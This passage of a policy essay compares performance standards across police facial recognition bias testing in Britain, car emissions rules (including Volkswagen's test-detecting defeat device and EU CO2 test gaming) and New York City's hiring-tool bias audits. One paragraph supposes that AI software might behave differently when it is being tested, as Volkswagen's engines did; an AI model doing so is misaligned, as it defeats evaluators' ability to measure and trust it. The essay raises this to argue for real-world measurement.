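| A legal code of practice | Unknown until the government writes it |
| Three times as many camera vans, from earlier funding | No, this expands use |

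The plan is therefore more than a performance standard, because it recognizes that accurate software can still intrude too much. This counts against a strong version of the third premise. It is unclear how much the limits will restrict police, though. In the announcement, "intelligence-led" means that police use the technology only when they "believe wanted people could be present in an area", and they could believe that about the center of a large city on any day of the year.

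One of the Home Office's own examples is hard to reconcile even with that rule. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. If most of the other 79 were not wanted for anything, the stops went beyond looking for wanted people. Many people would support such stops because someone has to check that offenders obey their conditions. But whether the law should allow them does not depend on how accurate the technology is.

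William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies, welcomed the plan but asked how necessity and proportionality would be measured. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he also asked which rules Parliament would put in the law itself and which it would leave to the code, and whether the watchdog would have enough money.

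The testing duty is vague too. The announcement does not set a maximum gap or any consequences for failing, and the database shows that a force can keep using a system that has failed. The laboratory's own criteria count a system as fair if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. A law that copied this would reward small tests, because the fewer people a test includes, the harder it is to distinguish a real gap from chance. For example, at the setting where the replacement's rates were 9.1 and 3.2 percent, the laboratory did not find the differences by ethnicity and gender significant with 401 people, but it might have with several thousand.

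Tests of the software don't cover whom officers choose to scan, just as they don't cover watchlists. South Wales Police use a phone app to photograph people and search for their faces. Ethnic minorities were 24 percent of the people scanned this way in 2025, compared with about 7 percent of the local population and 11 percent of those arrested, according to Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans* (2026). The numbers are small, 271 people in all, and the force is reviewing its approach. The laboratory's *Equitability study* (2023) examined how the software behind the app performs for different groups, but those percentages would have been the same even if the software made no errors.

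### Did testing make the expansion possible?

Most of the growth in database searches came before any bias test produced a good result. Forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, about 250,000 of them in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Police chiefs knew in the last months of 2024 that the software was biased, but in 2025 they were still encouraging officers to use it wherever they had a reasonable line of inquiry. The Home Office says it commissioned the bias test "alongside work to significantly increase" searching, so expansion was the policy before anyone knew the test's result.

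Testing has probably mattered more for live cameras. London's Metropolitan Police went back to using them after a good laboratory result. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reported that when the government opened its consultation, Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, said the live system "was, but no longer is, discriminatory". He presented this improvement as a reason to go ahead, but added that the system would still need legal safeguards and oversight. Good results also address what the public asks for. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) describes research in which 53 percent of people named accuracy as a top factor in regulating police use, and 33 percent named safeguards against bias.

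Ministers defend police use of facial recognition mainly by citing arrests. Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, calls it the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. Her department points to fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, which led to 173 arrests in about six months, while crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from a year earlier. However, crime might have fallen without the cameras. The police also say the cameras gave one false alert in almost half a million scans, but they had not released the full evaluation when Statewatch checked the claim for its article *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition, according to POST, Parliament's research office.

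Facial recognition would probably have spread without the bias tests, though live cameras might have spread more slowly. Ministers wanted the expansion for other reasons and had paid for the vans before they announced the testing duty. A bad result can still delay a force, as it did for seven months in Essex. Good results have helped the government answer one objection, but there is little evidence that they settled the others. The purchase of the new software may not have depended on its score either, since the laboratory's report already describes it as the algorithm the Home Office will use.

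### Bans and limits that ignore accuracy

Some campaigners want restrictions on police facial recognition that would apply however well it performs in tests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, has long argued that police use of face recognition is too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not" (Guariglia, 2025). In Britain, Privacy International (2026) told the government to ask first whether police should use the technology at all, and to ban the most harmful kinds. The government chose neither a complete ban in public places nor a moratorium, though Gikay (2026), a legal scholar at Brunel University, notes that proposals for both are common.

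San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020. San Francisco's ordinance cited racial injustice and continuous government monitoring. Better software could address only the first concern. The ban stopped the city from buying its own system but was less effective at preventing individual searches. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that officers in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, which had its own restrictions, had asked police elsewhere to run searches for them.

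New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020. After killings rose sharply, pressure over crime led the city to allow it again for violent crimes in 2022. Officers later received live alerts from a private camera network, which the new rules did not permit, and the police chief paused the alerts in 2025. The city's reversal fits the British evidence that governments expand police use of facial recognition because they want arrests, and do not need a good bias score to persuade them.

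Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has limited police use of live identification in public places by purpose. Police may use it only to search for particular victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the Act. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use. Croydon's cameras would have been much harder to justify under these rules, however accurate they were. The Act does not ban searches of stored photographs, like those on the Police National Database, and regulates them more lightly.

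Even a limit of this kind works only if governments respect it. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament let police use facial recognition to identify people at banned events, including the Budapest Pride march. Digital rights groups said this broke the AI Act. The march went ahead in June despite the ban.

British police have not kept to a legal limit on custody photographs. In 2012 the High Court ruled against the way they were keeping photographs of people who had not been convicted. An official review later found that the Police National Database still held "hundreds of thousands" of unlawfully retained images, and in 2023 the then biometrics commissioner thought there were probably several million, according to Computer Weekly. The inspectors found in November 2026 that forces were still keeping photographs they should have deleted. Each search compares the suspect's face with all of these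 photographs, so deleting them would prevent some wrong matches with any software. The proposed watchdog could ask a court to enforce a limit like this, which would test its powers better than checking bias scores would.

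## Car emissions: real cuts, better test results and cheating

Governments have set numerical limits on car exhaust since the 1960s, providing half a century of evidence about what firms do to pass a test. Carmakers have made cars far cleaner, but they have also tuned cars to do well in the laboratory, designed them around the details of a regulatory formula and, in some cases, cheated. Researchers can tell these responses apart more easily than in face recognition, because they can compare a car's emissions on the road with the official figure.

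### The Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90 percent by 1975. No car on sale could do this. Scholars call a rule technology-forcing if it demands a result that existing products cannot achieve and leaves firms to work out how. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016) describes the Clean Air Act as probably the most famous American example.

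The law let the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) postpone the limits by one year, and by early 1973 five American manufacturers had asked for the delay. The most promising technology was the catalytic converter, which passes exhaust over precious metals that turn the pollutants into harmless gases. Every carmaker argued that converters were not ready, according to the ruling reprinted in the US Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). Chrysler predicted that a large share would fail in customers' cars. Ford and General Motors were less pessimistic and offered to start using converters in California.

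William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, granted the delay but set interim limits for 1975. A car without controls emitted about 87 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, and Congress wanted 3.4. His limit was 15 grams nationally, which most models could meet without a converter, and 9 grams in California, which he thought would require one on every car. Californians bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so firms could learn to mass-produce converters without putting their whole output at risk. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* argues that the technology would have developed more slowly without the state's pressure.

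Carmakers fitted the first converters in 1975, but Congress postponed the full limits twice more and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile. New cars met the amended standards in 1981, according to *Milestones*, an EPA timeline. The carmakers were right that they could not meet the original deadline, but wrong if they meant that they could never achieve the goal.

Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues calculate in *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* that a new American car's emissions of carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides have each fallen by more than 99 percent per mile. Average carbon monoxide emissions fell from 83 grams per mile in the 1960s to half a gram in 2020. To estimate how much of the decline the law caused, the researchers compared California's limits with the weaker federal ones, and cars with light trucks. Emissions fell when and where the limits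 tightened, and the researchers attribute between 50 and 100 percent of the decline to the standards. Buyer demand probably doesn't explain it, since few people know how much carbon monoxide their car emits.

The improvement also appears outside the official test. Jacobsen and colleagues checked it against 12 million inspections of used cars in Colorado and more than 50 million roadside sensor readings of cars in ordinary traffic.

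### What made the standard work

The test measured the harmful substances themselves, in grams, and a catalytic converter removes them on the road as well as in the test. Enforcement also continued after the sale. Several years after a model comes out, its manufacturer must test a sample of used cars, some with as many as 150,000 miles, and the EPA audits some of the results. If the cars fail, the company has to recall and repair the model. Between 1975 and 2008, recalls covered 80 million vehicles, about 16 percent of those sold, although some involved only minor reclassifications. Recalls are expensive, so engineers usually aim for emissions well below the limit.

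Competition also helped. Catalyst suppliers, who stood to gain from the new market, did much of the development. In 1969 the big carmakers had settled a federal lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the settlement barred them from sharing pollution-control research. Vinsel points out in *Establishing the State of the Art* that this also left everyone short of information, and the EPA had to use its own assessments and hearings to find out what was technically possible.

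However, an ambitious rule is not enough to make firms adopt a technology. In 1969 the US Department of Transportation tried to force carmakers to adopt airbags, but they did not become standard equipment until the 1990s. In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) compare the airbag and emissions rules and argue that how regulators implement such rules strongly affects whether the technology develops and spreads.

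The exhaust limits had unplanned effects too. Lead ruins catalytic converters, so oil companies had to sell unleaded gasoline. By 1999, the phase-out of lead had helped cut lead in the air by 94 percent from its 1980 level, according to the EPA. Converters also work best when the engine burns a precise mix of fuel and air, so engineers added sensors and computers. Johnson notes that nobody at the time expected emissions rules to help turn the car into a computer on wheels. Those computers later made it possible to write software that recognizes an emissions test.

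The main weakness of the standards is that they apply mostly to new cars. Vehicles more than 10 to 15 years old produce most of the pollution. Stricter limits can make this worse by raising the price of new cars, so people keep old ones longer. Even so, Jacobsen and colleagues estimate that the limits introduced in the 2000s had benefits 10 to 15 times their costs.

### Japan's Top Runner scheme

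Congress chose its 90 percent target without knowing whether anyone could reach it. Japan's Top Runner scheme, which began in 1999, avoids this problem by basing its targets on products already on sale. Officials find the most efficient product in each category, such as refrigerators or cars of a certain weight, and base a standard on its efficiency that every manufacturer must meet a few years later. Each company must meet the standard on average across its sales, so it can still sell some less efficient models. Officials then repeat the process with the most efficient product at that time.

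Top Runner uses a ranking to set a minimum standard that keeps rising, so a firm that doesn't improve will eventually fail to meet it. The leader has mixed incentives. It gains time while its rivals catch up, but improving further may raise the standard it must meet.

Japan's economy ministry reported that manufacturers met or beat most early targets. The fuel economy of gasoline cars improved by about 23 percent between 1995 and 2005, reaching the 2010 target five years early. Air conditioners improved by 68 percent in seven years, compared with the 66 percent officials had expected. Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, and without a comparison group nobody can say how much.

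Some of the reported gains were not real. In 2006 Japan replaced its refrigerator test because refrigerators used far more electricity in people's kitchens than their labels showed. In 2016 Mitsubishi Motors admitted that it had overstated the fuel economy of hundreds of thousands of small cars. It later admitted that it had used improper test methods for 25 years. When a target rises automatically, firms face constant pressure to improve their test scores as well as their products.

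### Four responses to Europe's carbon dioxide limits

The European Union (EU) announced its first binding limits on carbon dioxide from cars in 2007. By 2015 the new cars that each manufacturer sold had to average no more than 130 grams per kilometer in a laboratory test, with an adjustment for weight. A company that stayed at the 2007 average of 146 grams would have owed about €1,280 in penalties for every car, according to *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (Reynaert, 2020).

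| Response | Example | Lawful? | Effect on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better engineering | A more efficient engine | Yes | Lower emissions |
| Tuning to the test | Taping over gaps in the bodywork for the test | Usually | None |
| Designing around the formula | Plug-in hybrids that drivers seldom charge | Yes | A much smaller cut than the official one |
| Fraud | Software that recognizes the test | No | Emissions above the limit |

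Reynaert finds that official emissions fell by 14 percent between the policy's announcement and 2011, and that the rate of technical progress, measured using official figures, doubled. Manufacturers did not achieve this by selling smaller cars. However, only 30 percent of the extra progress showed up in fuel use on the road, and he attributes the other 70 percent to gaming. In his simulation of the whole policy, real emissions fall by 5 percent, compared with the EU's target of 18 percent.

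The old laboratory test gave manufacturers many ways to improve their results. A professional driver ran the car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds, at a private test facility that the carmakers paid. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) describes firms removing optional equipment, side mirrors and roof racks, overinflating the tires and taping the seams between body panels. Firms could also tune the engine to run especially well at the test speeds. The rules did not expressly forbid most of these practices.

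To measure the effect, Reynaert and Sallee used fuel-card records from 266,000 drivers of company cars in the Netherlands. Each time a driver filled up, the card recorded the liters bought and the odometer reading. Cars that came out in the late 1990s used about 12 percent more fuel than their official rating, and this gap changed fairly little until the EU announced its limits. For cars that came out in 2014, the gap was almost 55 percent. It increased greatly for all ten brands they compared.

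Changes in traffic or weather cannot explain much of the growth in the gap, because it also grew when the researchers compared older and newer models driven in the same month. The timing points to the limits and the national car taxes based on the same test as causes. This is close to what Goodhart described, since the test stopped being a consistent guide to fuel use once money depended on it.

### Weight-based targets and plug-in hybrids

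A standard is attribute-based if the limit depends on another feature of the product. In Europe that feature was weight. Each kilogram above 1,370 added 0.046 grams to the limit, and each kilogram below it subtracted the same amount. A typical sport utility vehicle of 1,650 kilograms therefore counted against a limit of about 143 grams, and a compact car of 1,250 kilograms against 124.5. Making a car 100 kilograms lighter would save fuel but also lower its limit by 4.6 grams.

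Germany, whose manufacturers make heavier cars, lobbied for a formula that raised the limit steeply with size or weight, while France and Italy wanted one flat limit for everyone. Reynaert estimates that a flat limit would have cut real emissions by 11 percent, about twice as much as the weight-based one, partly because firms would have shifted sales toward lighter cars.

Japan's fuel economy standards also depend on weight, but the target changes in steps, so a slightly heavier car can face a much easier target. The economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee found that an unusual number of Japanese cars weighed just enough to qualify for an easier target. They estimated that firms had made about a tenth of cars heavier in response, by 110 kilograms on average. American standards vary with a car's footprint, the area between its wheels. Crooks, a journalist, called Ito and Sallee's paper the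 strongest evidence yet that such rules encourage bigger cars.

Plug-in hybrids have both an engine and a battery that drivers can charge from the grid. Their official emissions figures can depend heavily on how much driving regulators expect people to do on a charged battery. Each figure is an average of the car's emissions with a charged battery and with an empty one, weighted by that expected share of driving. The share rises with the car's electric range.

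Suppose a plug-in hybrid emits nothing in electric mode and 150 grams per kilometer when it runs on its engine. If the formula assumes 85 percent electric driving, the official figure is 22.5 grams. If the owner drives only 25 percent of the distance on electricity, the car emits 112.5 grams, five times as much. The error comes from the assumed share of electric driving, so it would remain even if the laboratory measured both modes perfectly.

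The gap for actual plug-in hybrids is about this large. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), a report from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), finds that those registered in 2023 emit about five times their official CO2 value, up from about 3.7 times for those registered in 2021. According to the trade site newmobility.news, drivers charge less often than the formula assumes, and the engine often runs even in electric mode. Newer models also tend to have a longer electric range, which raises the assumed electric share whether or not drivers charge more often. This may be one reason the gap is growing.

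This is not fraud, and plug-in hybrids are still an improvement. Those registered in 2022 emitted an average of 139.5 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer on the road, about 23 percent less than cars with only a combustion engine, according to Autocar's *Report finds WLTP hugely over-estimates car fuel economy*. But manufacturers get credit for a much larger cut. The ICCT estimates that each year's sales add about 20 million tons of carbon dioxide that the official figures leave out, based on an average gap of 99 grams per kilometer, a lifetime of 240,000 kilometers per car and 840,000 new cars a year.

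The EU made the assumed electric share more realistic in 2025 and planned another correction for 2027. The Öko-Institut, a German research institute, has calculated more accurate shares from the records of a million plug-in hybrids. But in June 2026, a draft in the European Parliament proposed suspending future corrections. Firms that have invested in a product that does well under a formula lose money when the formula is fixed, so they have a reason to fight the change.

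### Volkswagen's defeat device

The best-known fraud in car testing involved nitrogen oxides, not carbon dioxide. Nitrogen oxides damage the lungs, and the United States limited them more strictly than Europe did. Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars there, but its engineers could meet the limits only by running the pollution controls in a way that used more fuel or wore out parts sooner.

The engineers solved the problem with software. A car on laboratory rollers follows a known pattern of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. The engine's computer checked for signs like these, ran the pollution controls fully when it detected a test, and turned them down in ordinary driving. The cars passed in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the limit when driven on the road.

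Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2013 during a project for the ICCT. They put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them around California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. The same Volkswagens did well when California's air regulator tested them in its laboratory. Neither result proved fraud on its own, but it was hard to find an innocent explanation for both.

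Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested them again and found emissions were still too high. In September 2015, after officials refused to approve its diesels for the next model year, the company admitted using software to cheat on the tests. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the cheating software. The chief executive resigned, and in 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States. Jacobsen and colleagues put its payments there at $22 billion, the largest car settlement in the country's history. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers of fraud.

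Diesels from many other manufacturers also emitted far more on European roads than in the laboratory, and it was often unclear whether the manufacturers had broken the law. The EU banned defeat devices but let manufacturers reduce pollution controls when this was necessary to protect the engine. Some firms used that exception to turn the controls down outside a certain temperature range. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled against software that kept the controls fully working only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius, because parts of Europe are colder than that for much of the year. Whether a firm's conduct counted as lawful tuning or fraud therefore depended partly on how broadly the courts let it interpret the exception.

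### New tests and fuel meters

The EU has since changed what it measures. From 2017 it replaced the old laboratory test with a longer one that has higher speeds and takes account of optional equipment. That year it also began requiring road tests with portable equipment for nitrogen oxides and fine particles, though it initially let cars emit about twice the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Diesel cars that passed the road test were much cleaner in everyday use than earlier ones, but the test sets no limit for carbon dioxide.

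The EU relies on fuel meters to monitor cars' carbon dioxide emissions. Since 2021, every new car with an engine has had to carry a device that records its fuel use and distance travelled. Garages read the data during servicing if the owner agrees, and some cars send it to the manufacturer wirelessly. National authorities must also test cars already in use to check their official carbon dioxide values, according to the European Commission.

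The table shows how much more carbon dioxide cars emit on the road than in the official test, according to Díaz and colleagues. The drivers' reports come from a German website where people log their fuel use.

| Year of registration | Official test | Source of road data | Cars without a plug | Plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Old | Drivers' reports | 4% | – |
| 2016 | Old | Drivers' reports | 37% | – |
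| 2018 | Old | Drivers' reports | 30% | – |
| 2018 | New | Drivers' reports | 8% | – |
| 2021 | New | Fuel meters | 18% | 265% |
| 2023 | New | Drivers' reports | 12% | – |
| 2023 | New | Fuel meters | 19% | 401% |

The new test removed most of the gap for ordinary cars. The gap has since grown again, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first looked. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) reported that it rose from about 8 percent for cars built in 2018 to 14 percent for those built in 2022. The 2026 report uses data from the same website but puts the recent figure at 11 to 12 percent. It assumes slightly less carbon dioxide per unit of fuel, which alone would reduce a 14 percent gap to about that level. It also suggests that the gap stopped growing in 2024. The fuel meters show a larger gap than the website, probably because they include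 more company cars.

Manufacturers may also have affected the starting point. The EU planned to base its limits for the early 2020s on cars' emissions in the new test, so higher initial readings would make later limits easier to meet. In 2018 the European Commission reported signs that some firms were inflating their readings, for example by starting a test with an empty battery. If so, the gap between test and real-world emissions looked smaller in 2018 than it should have, and some of its later growth was only a return to normal. The EU then changed the rules to close this loophole.

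Over a longer period, the EU achieved a real reduction in car emissions, but only about a third of the official one. Dornoff and colleagues estimate that the official emissions of combustion and hybrid cars fell by 19.5 percent (28 grams per kilometer) between 2009 and 2022, while real emissions fell by 5.8 percent (10 grams per kilometer).

Since then, nearly all the progress has come from electric cars. Between 2018 and 2023, average emissions for all new cars fell by 28 percent in official tests and by 15 percent on the road, according to Díaz and colleagues. Excluding electric cars, emissions on the road fell by only 1 percent. This is partly a success for the limits, since selling electric cars is one way manufacturers can meet them, and electric cars produce no tailpipe emissions on the road.

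The meters could also change what the rules reward. Under EU law, the Commission is to work out by the end of 2026 how to adjust each manufacturer's results from 2030 if the gap between laboratory and real-world emissions grows. The ICCT thinks the adjustments could begin in 2027. Firms would then gain nothing from improving only their laboratory results, but they would have a new reason to influence the meters, which they install themselves.

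### Who gains when carmakers game the test

Gaming most obviously harms car buyers, who spend more on fuel than the label led them to expect. ICCT (2017) estimated the difference at about €400 a year for an average driver. But an accurate label would not have reduced the fuel that the same car used.

Reynaert and Sallee ask what buyers would have paid if manufacturers had complied honestly. In their main simulation, a rule requires a 5 percent cut in average fuel consumption, and manufacturers can meet it either by changing prices to sell more of their efficient models or by gaming the test. Gaming costs the average household €17 by misleading people into buying the wrong car, but it also saves manufacturers the cost of complying, and the resulting lower prices are worth €232 to the household. The average household therefore gains €215, even if the false figures fool buyers completely.

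How much households lose from gaming depends on the alternative. Compared with a case where manufacturers could save fuel with technology worth more to buyers than it cost, gaming would leave them €375 worse off. Compared with having no rule at all, it would leave them €24 worse off, because firms could charge more for cars that only looked efficient.

Climate damage is greater than under honest compliance in every version of the simulation. In the main version, the average new car emits about 6 percent more, and firms sell almost 5 percent more cars. Drivers and manufacturers may therefore both benefit from a weak test, while most of the harm falls on people in other countries and later generations, who do not buy the cars. This may help explain why the gap grew for so many years without much protest from customers.

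Competition also penalizes honest firms. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that if only one firm games the test, its profits rise by 20 percent without a rule and 38 percent with one. If every firm but one games the test, the honest firm loses 10 percent of its profits without a rule and 16 percent with one. Because the rule nearly doubles the gain from being the only firm to cheat, a regulator who tightens a limit without improving the test should expect more gaming.

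### The carmakers' reply

ACEA, the European car manufacturers' association, objected in 2024 that the drivers' reports behind the ICCT's estimate were "not fully representative" and said that only the official fuel meters could settle the matter, according to Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. Data since collected from the meters in almost 8 million cars show a larger gap.

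Their better argument is that a laboratory test exists to compare cars. No single number can predict fuel use for both a careful driver in a flat city and a fast one in the mountains, but a fixed test at least measures every car the same way. If every car used 20 percent more fuel than the figure on its label, buyers could still pick the most efficient one, and regulators could allow for the difference.

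Reynaert and Sallee's data partly support this. The gap between official and on-road figures grew across the whole industry, and it did not vary much more between models in 2014 than it had before. But buyers can't rely on small differences between official figures. Between 2021 and 2023, the average gap for cars without a plug was 9 percent for Toyota and 26 percent for Renault. At those averages, a Renault with an official figure of 115 grams would emit about 145 on the road, and a Toyota with an official figure of 125 would emit about 136. Some of this difference may be due to how people drive each brand. The official figures are badly misleading for comparing a plug-in hybrid with an ordinary car.

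The European Environment Agency describes the test as a way to represent real driving as well as to compare vehicles, and the EU uses the results to decide whether emissions are falling. A proportionally steady gap between test results and road emissions would do little harm to that second use, because a 20 percent cut in the test would still be a 20 percent cut on the road, but if the gap grows, part of the cut measured in the test did not happen on the road.

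### Cleaner engines and better recognizers

AI developers face several of the pressures that carmakers did. They know roughly what a test will contain, they can prepare for it, and they lose business if competitors score better. AI software might also behave differently in a test. The history of car testing suggests that outsiders need to measure products in ordinary use, since a laboratory result could not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating.

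The analogy is weaker when meeting an AI standard also makes the product more capable. Exhaust is a by-product, so a catalytic converter can remove pollution without making the car faster or more useful. Jacobsen and colleagues found that the American exhaust limits did not change horsepower or fuel economy, so the limits gave carmakers almost no incentive to build more capable cars. An accuracy standard for face recognition gives vendors an incentive to improve capability almost by definition, because a system that makes fewer errors is a better product, which the police may use in more places.

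Carbon dioxide lies somewhere between the two. A car that burns less fuel is cheaper to run, so its owner may drive more. The extra driving usually cancels only part of the fuel saving, and a more efficient car still does less harm on each trip.

Cars do cause harm that a cleaner engine cannot fix, because they take up space and injure people. London used to reward cleaner engines by exempting electric cars from its congestion charge. But an electric car holds up a bus as much as a diesel does, and the city ended the exemption in December 2025 as the number of electric cars grew.

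## Bias audits and accuracy duties for high-risk AI

Two of the best-known laws on testing AI set no published limit like the one carmakers had to meet for exhaust. New York City's Local Law 144 prescribes how to calculate a bias figure for hiring software, but employers may use the software whatever the figure is. The EU's AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy from systems it classes as high-risk, and mostly leaves companies and standards bodies to decide how much is appropriate. Firms may still aim for a particular number under either law if they find one elsewhere.

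### Which hiring tools New York covers

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its implementing rules allow an employer to use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. It covers software that uses statistics, machine learning or other AI to score, label, rank or recommend people, but only when the employer uses it to screen applicants for a particular job or candidates for promotion. It does not cover software that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply.

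The law also applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 40 percent of the weight, an interview 35 percent and references 25 percent. The law applies because the score has the most weight. If the employer raises the interview to 40 percent and lowers references to 20, the score no longer outweighs every other criterion. The employer then needs no audit as long as the score cannot overrule other conclusions, even though the software and the score's weight have not changed.

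### How to calculate an impact ratio

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides that rate by the rate of the group with the highest rate to get the impact ratio. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. These rows come from an example in the city's rules.

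| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.981 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The tool selected 95 of 226 Black men, or 42.0 percent, and dividing that rate by 52.2 percent gives a ratio of about 0.81. Ratios for small groups are unstable. If the tool had selected one more Native American woman, that group's ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90. The rules therefore let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, though the auditor must justify this and still report the group's size and selection rate.

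Many tools score candidates without selecting anyone. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median score of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are spread on either side of the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of those are men, women get interviews at a ninth of the men's rate. The researchers work for Holistic AI, a company that carries out these audits.

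The employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but this law does not require the employer to provide one.

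In the terms used for the face recognition laws, New York City's Local Law 144 creates a duty to measure a performance gap but sets no floor, so there is no passing score. According to the city's guidance, employers do not have to take any particular step in response to what a bias audit finds. An employer whose tool selected women at half the rate of men could publish a ratio of 0.50 and comply with the law, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

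### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In late 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. The students and the researchers who organized the search found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates (Wright and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

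The rest did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law did not cover their tools. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The researchers call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

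A larger collection of audits suggests that publication remained rare. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year looking for every audit published up to November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports, and only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500 had published any. According to an industry report, more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant-tracking software. Much of that software may not count as an automated decision tool, so the two figures do not measure noncompliance either.

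In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that some of their clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private, and that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market had impact ratios below 0.8. One employer took down a report that showed low ratios for two groups, possibly because it had stopped using the tool. It did not reply when the researchers asked.

### A regulator that found one problem

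The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department found one problem when it checked the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department.

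The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It also has a larger budget and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells companies to expect more aggressive enforcement and to list their hiring tools. Law firms sell such advice, so they have a reason to emphasize the risk, but the department does have more staff and money. Tougher enforcement should uncover hidden audits, but it would not help with an employer that had changed its weights to put a tool lawfully out of scope.

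### The four-fifths rule as an unofficial target

Federal guidelines do give employers a number to aim for. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, calls this "merely a rule of thumb". A ratio just above or below 0.80 does not settle whether a practice is discriminatory.

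Local Law 144 makes the rule of thumb more important by requiring employers to publish the ratio it uses. An employer that posts 0.75 complies with the law but gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. Posting nothing risks city fines of up to $1,500 a day, or about $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues argue that a discrimination case can cost much more, so a lawyer may well advise a client with a low ratio to break the city's law. The published results would then look good even if no tool had improved.

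The published figures fit that explanation, but they do not prove it. Nearly all of the 386 ratios in the Cornell sample were above 0.8, but Gerchick and colleagues report that 53 percent of the audits in their larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.8. Both can be true because a full audit contains 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups, and every combination of the two. If 4 percent of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about 60 percent of full audits would include one. The second result does show that many employers are willing to publish a low ratio. An unusual number of ratios just above 0.80 would be better evidence that firms treat 0.8 as a target, similar to the cluster of Japanese cars that weighed just enough to qualify for an easier fuel standard.

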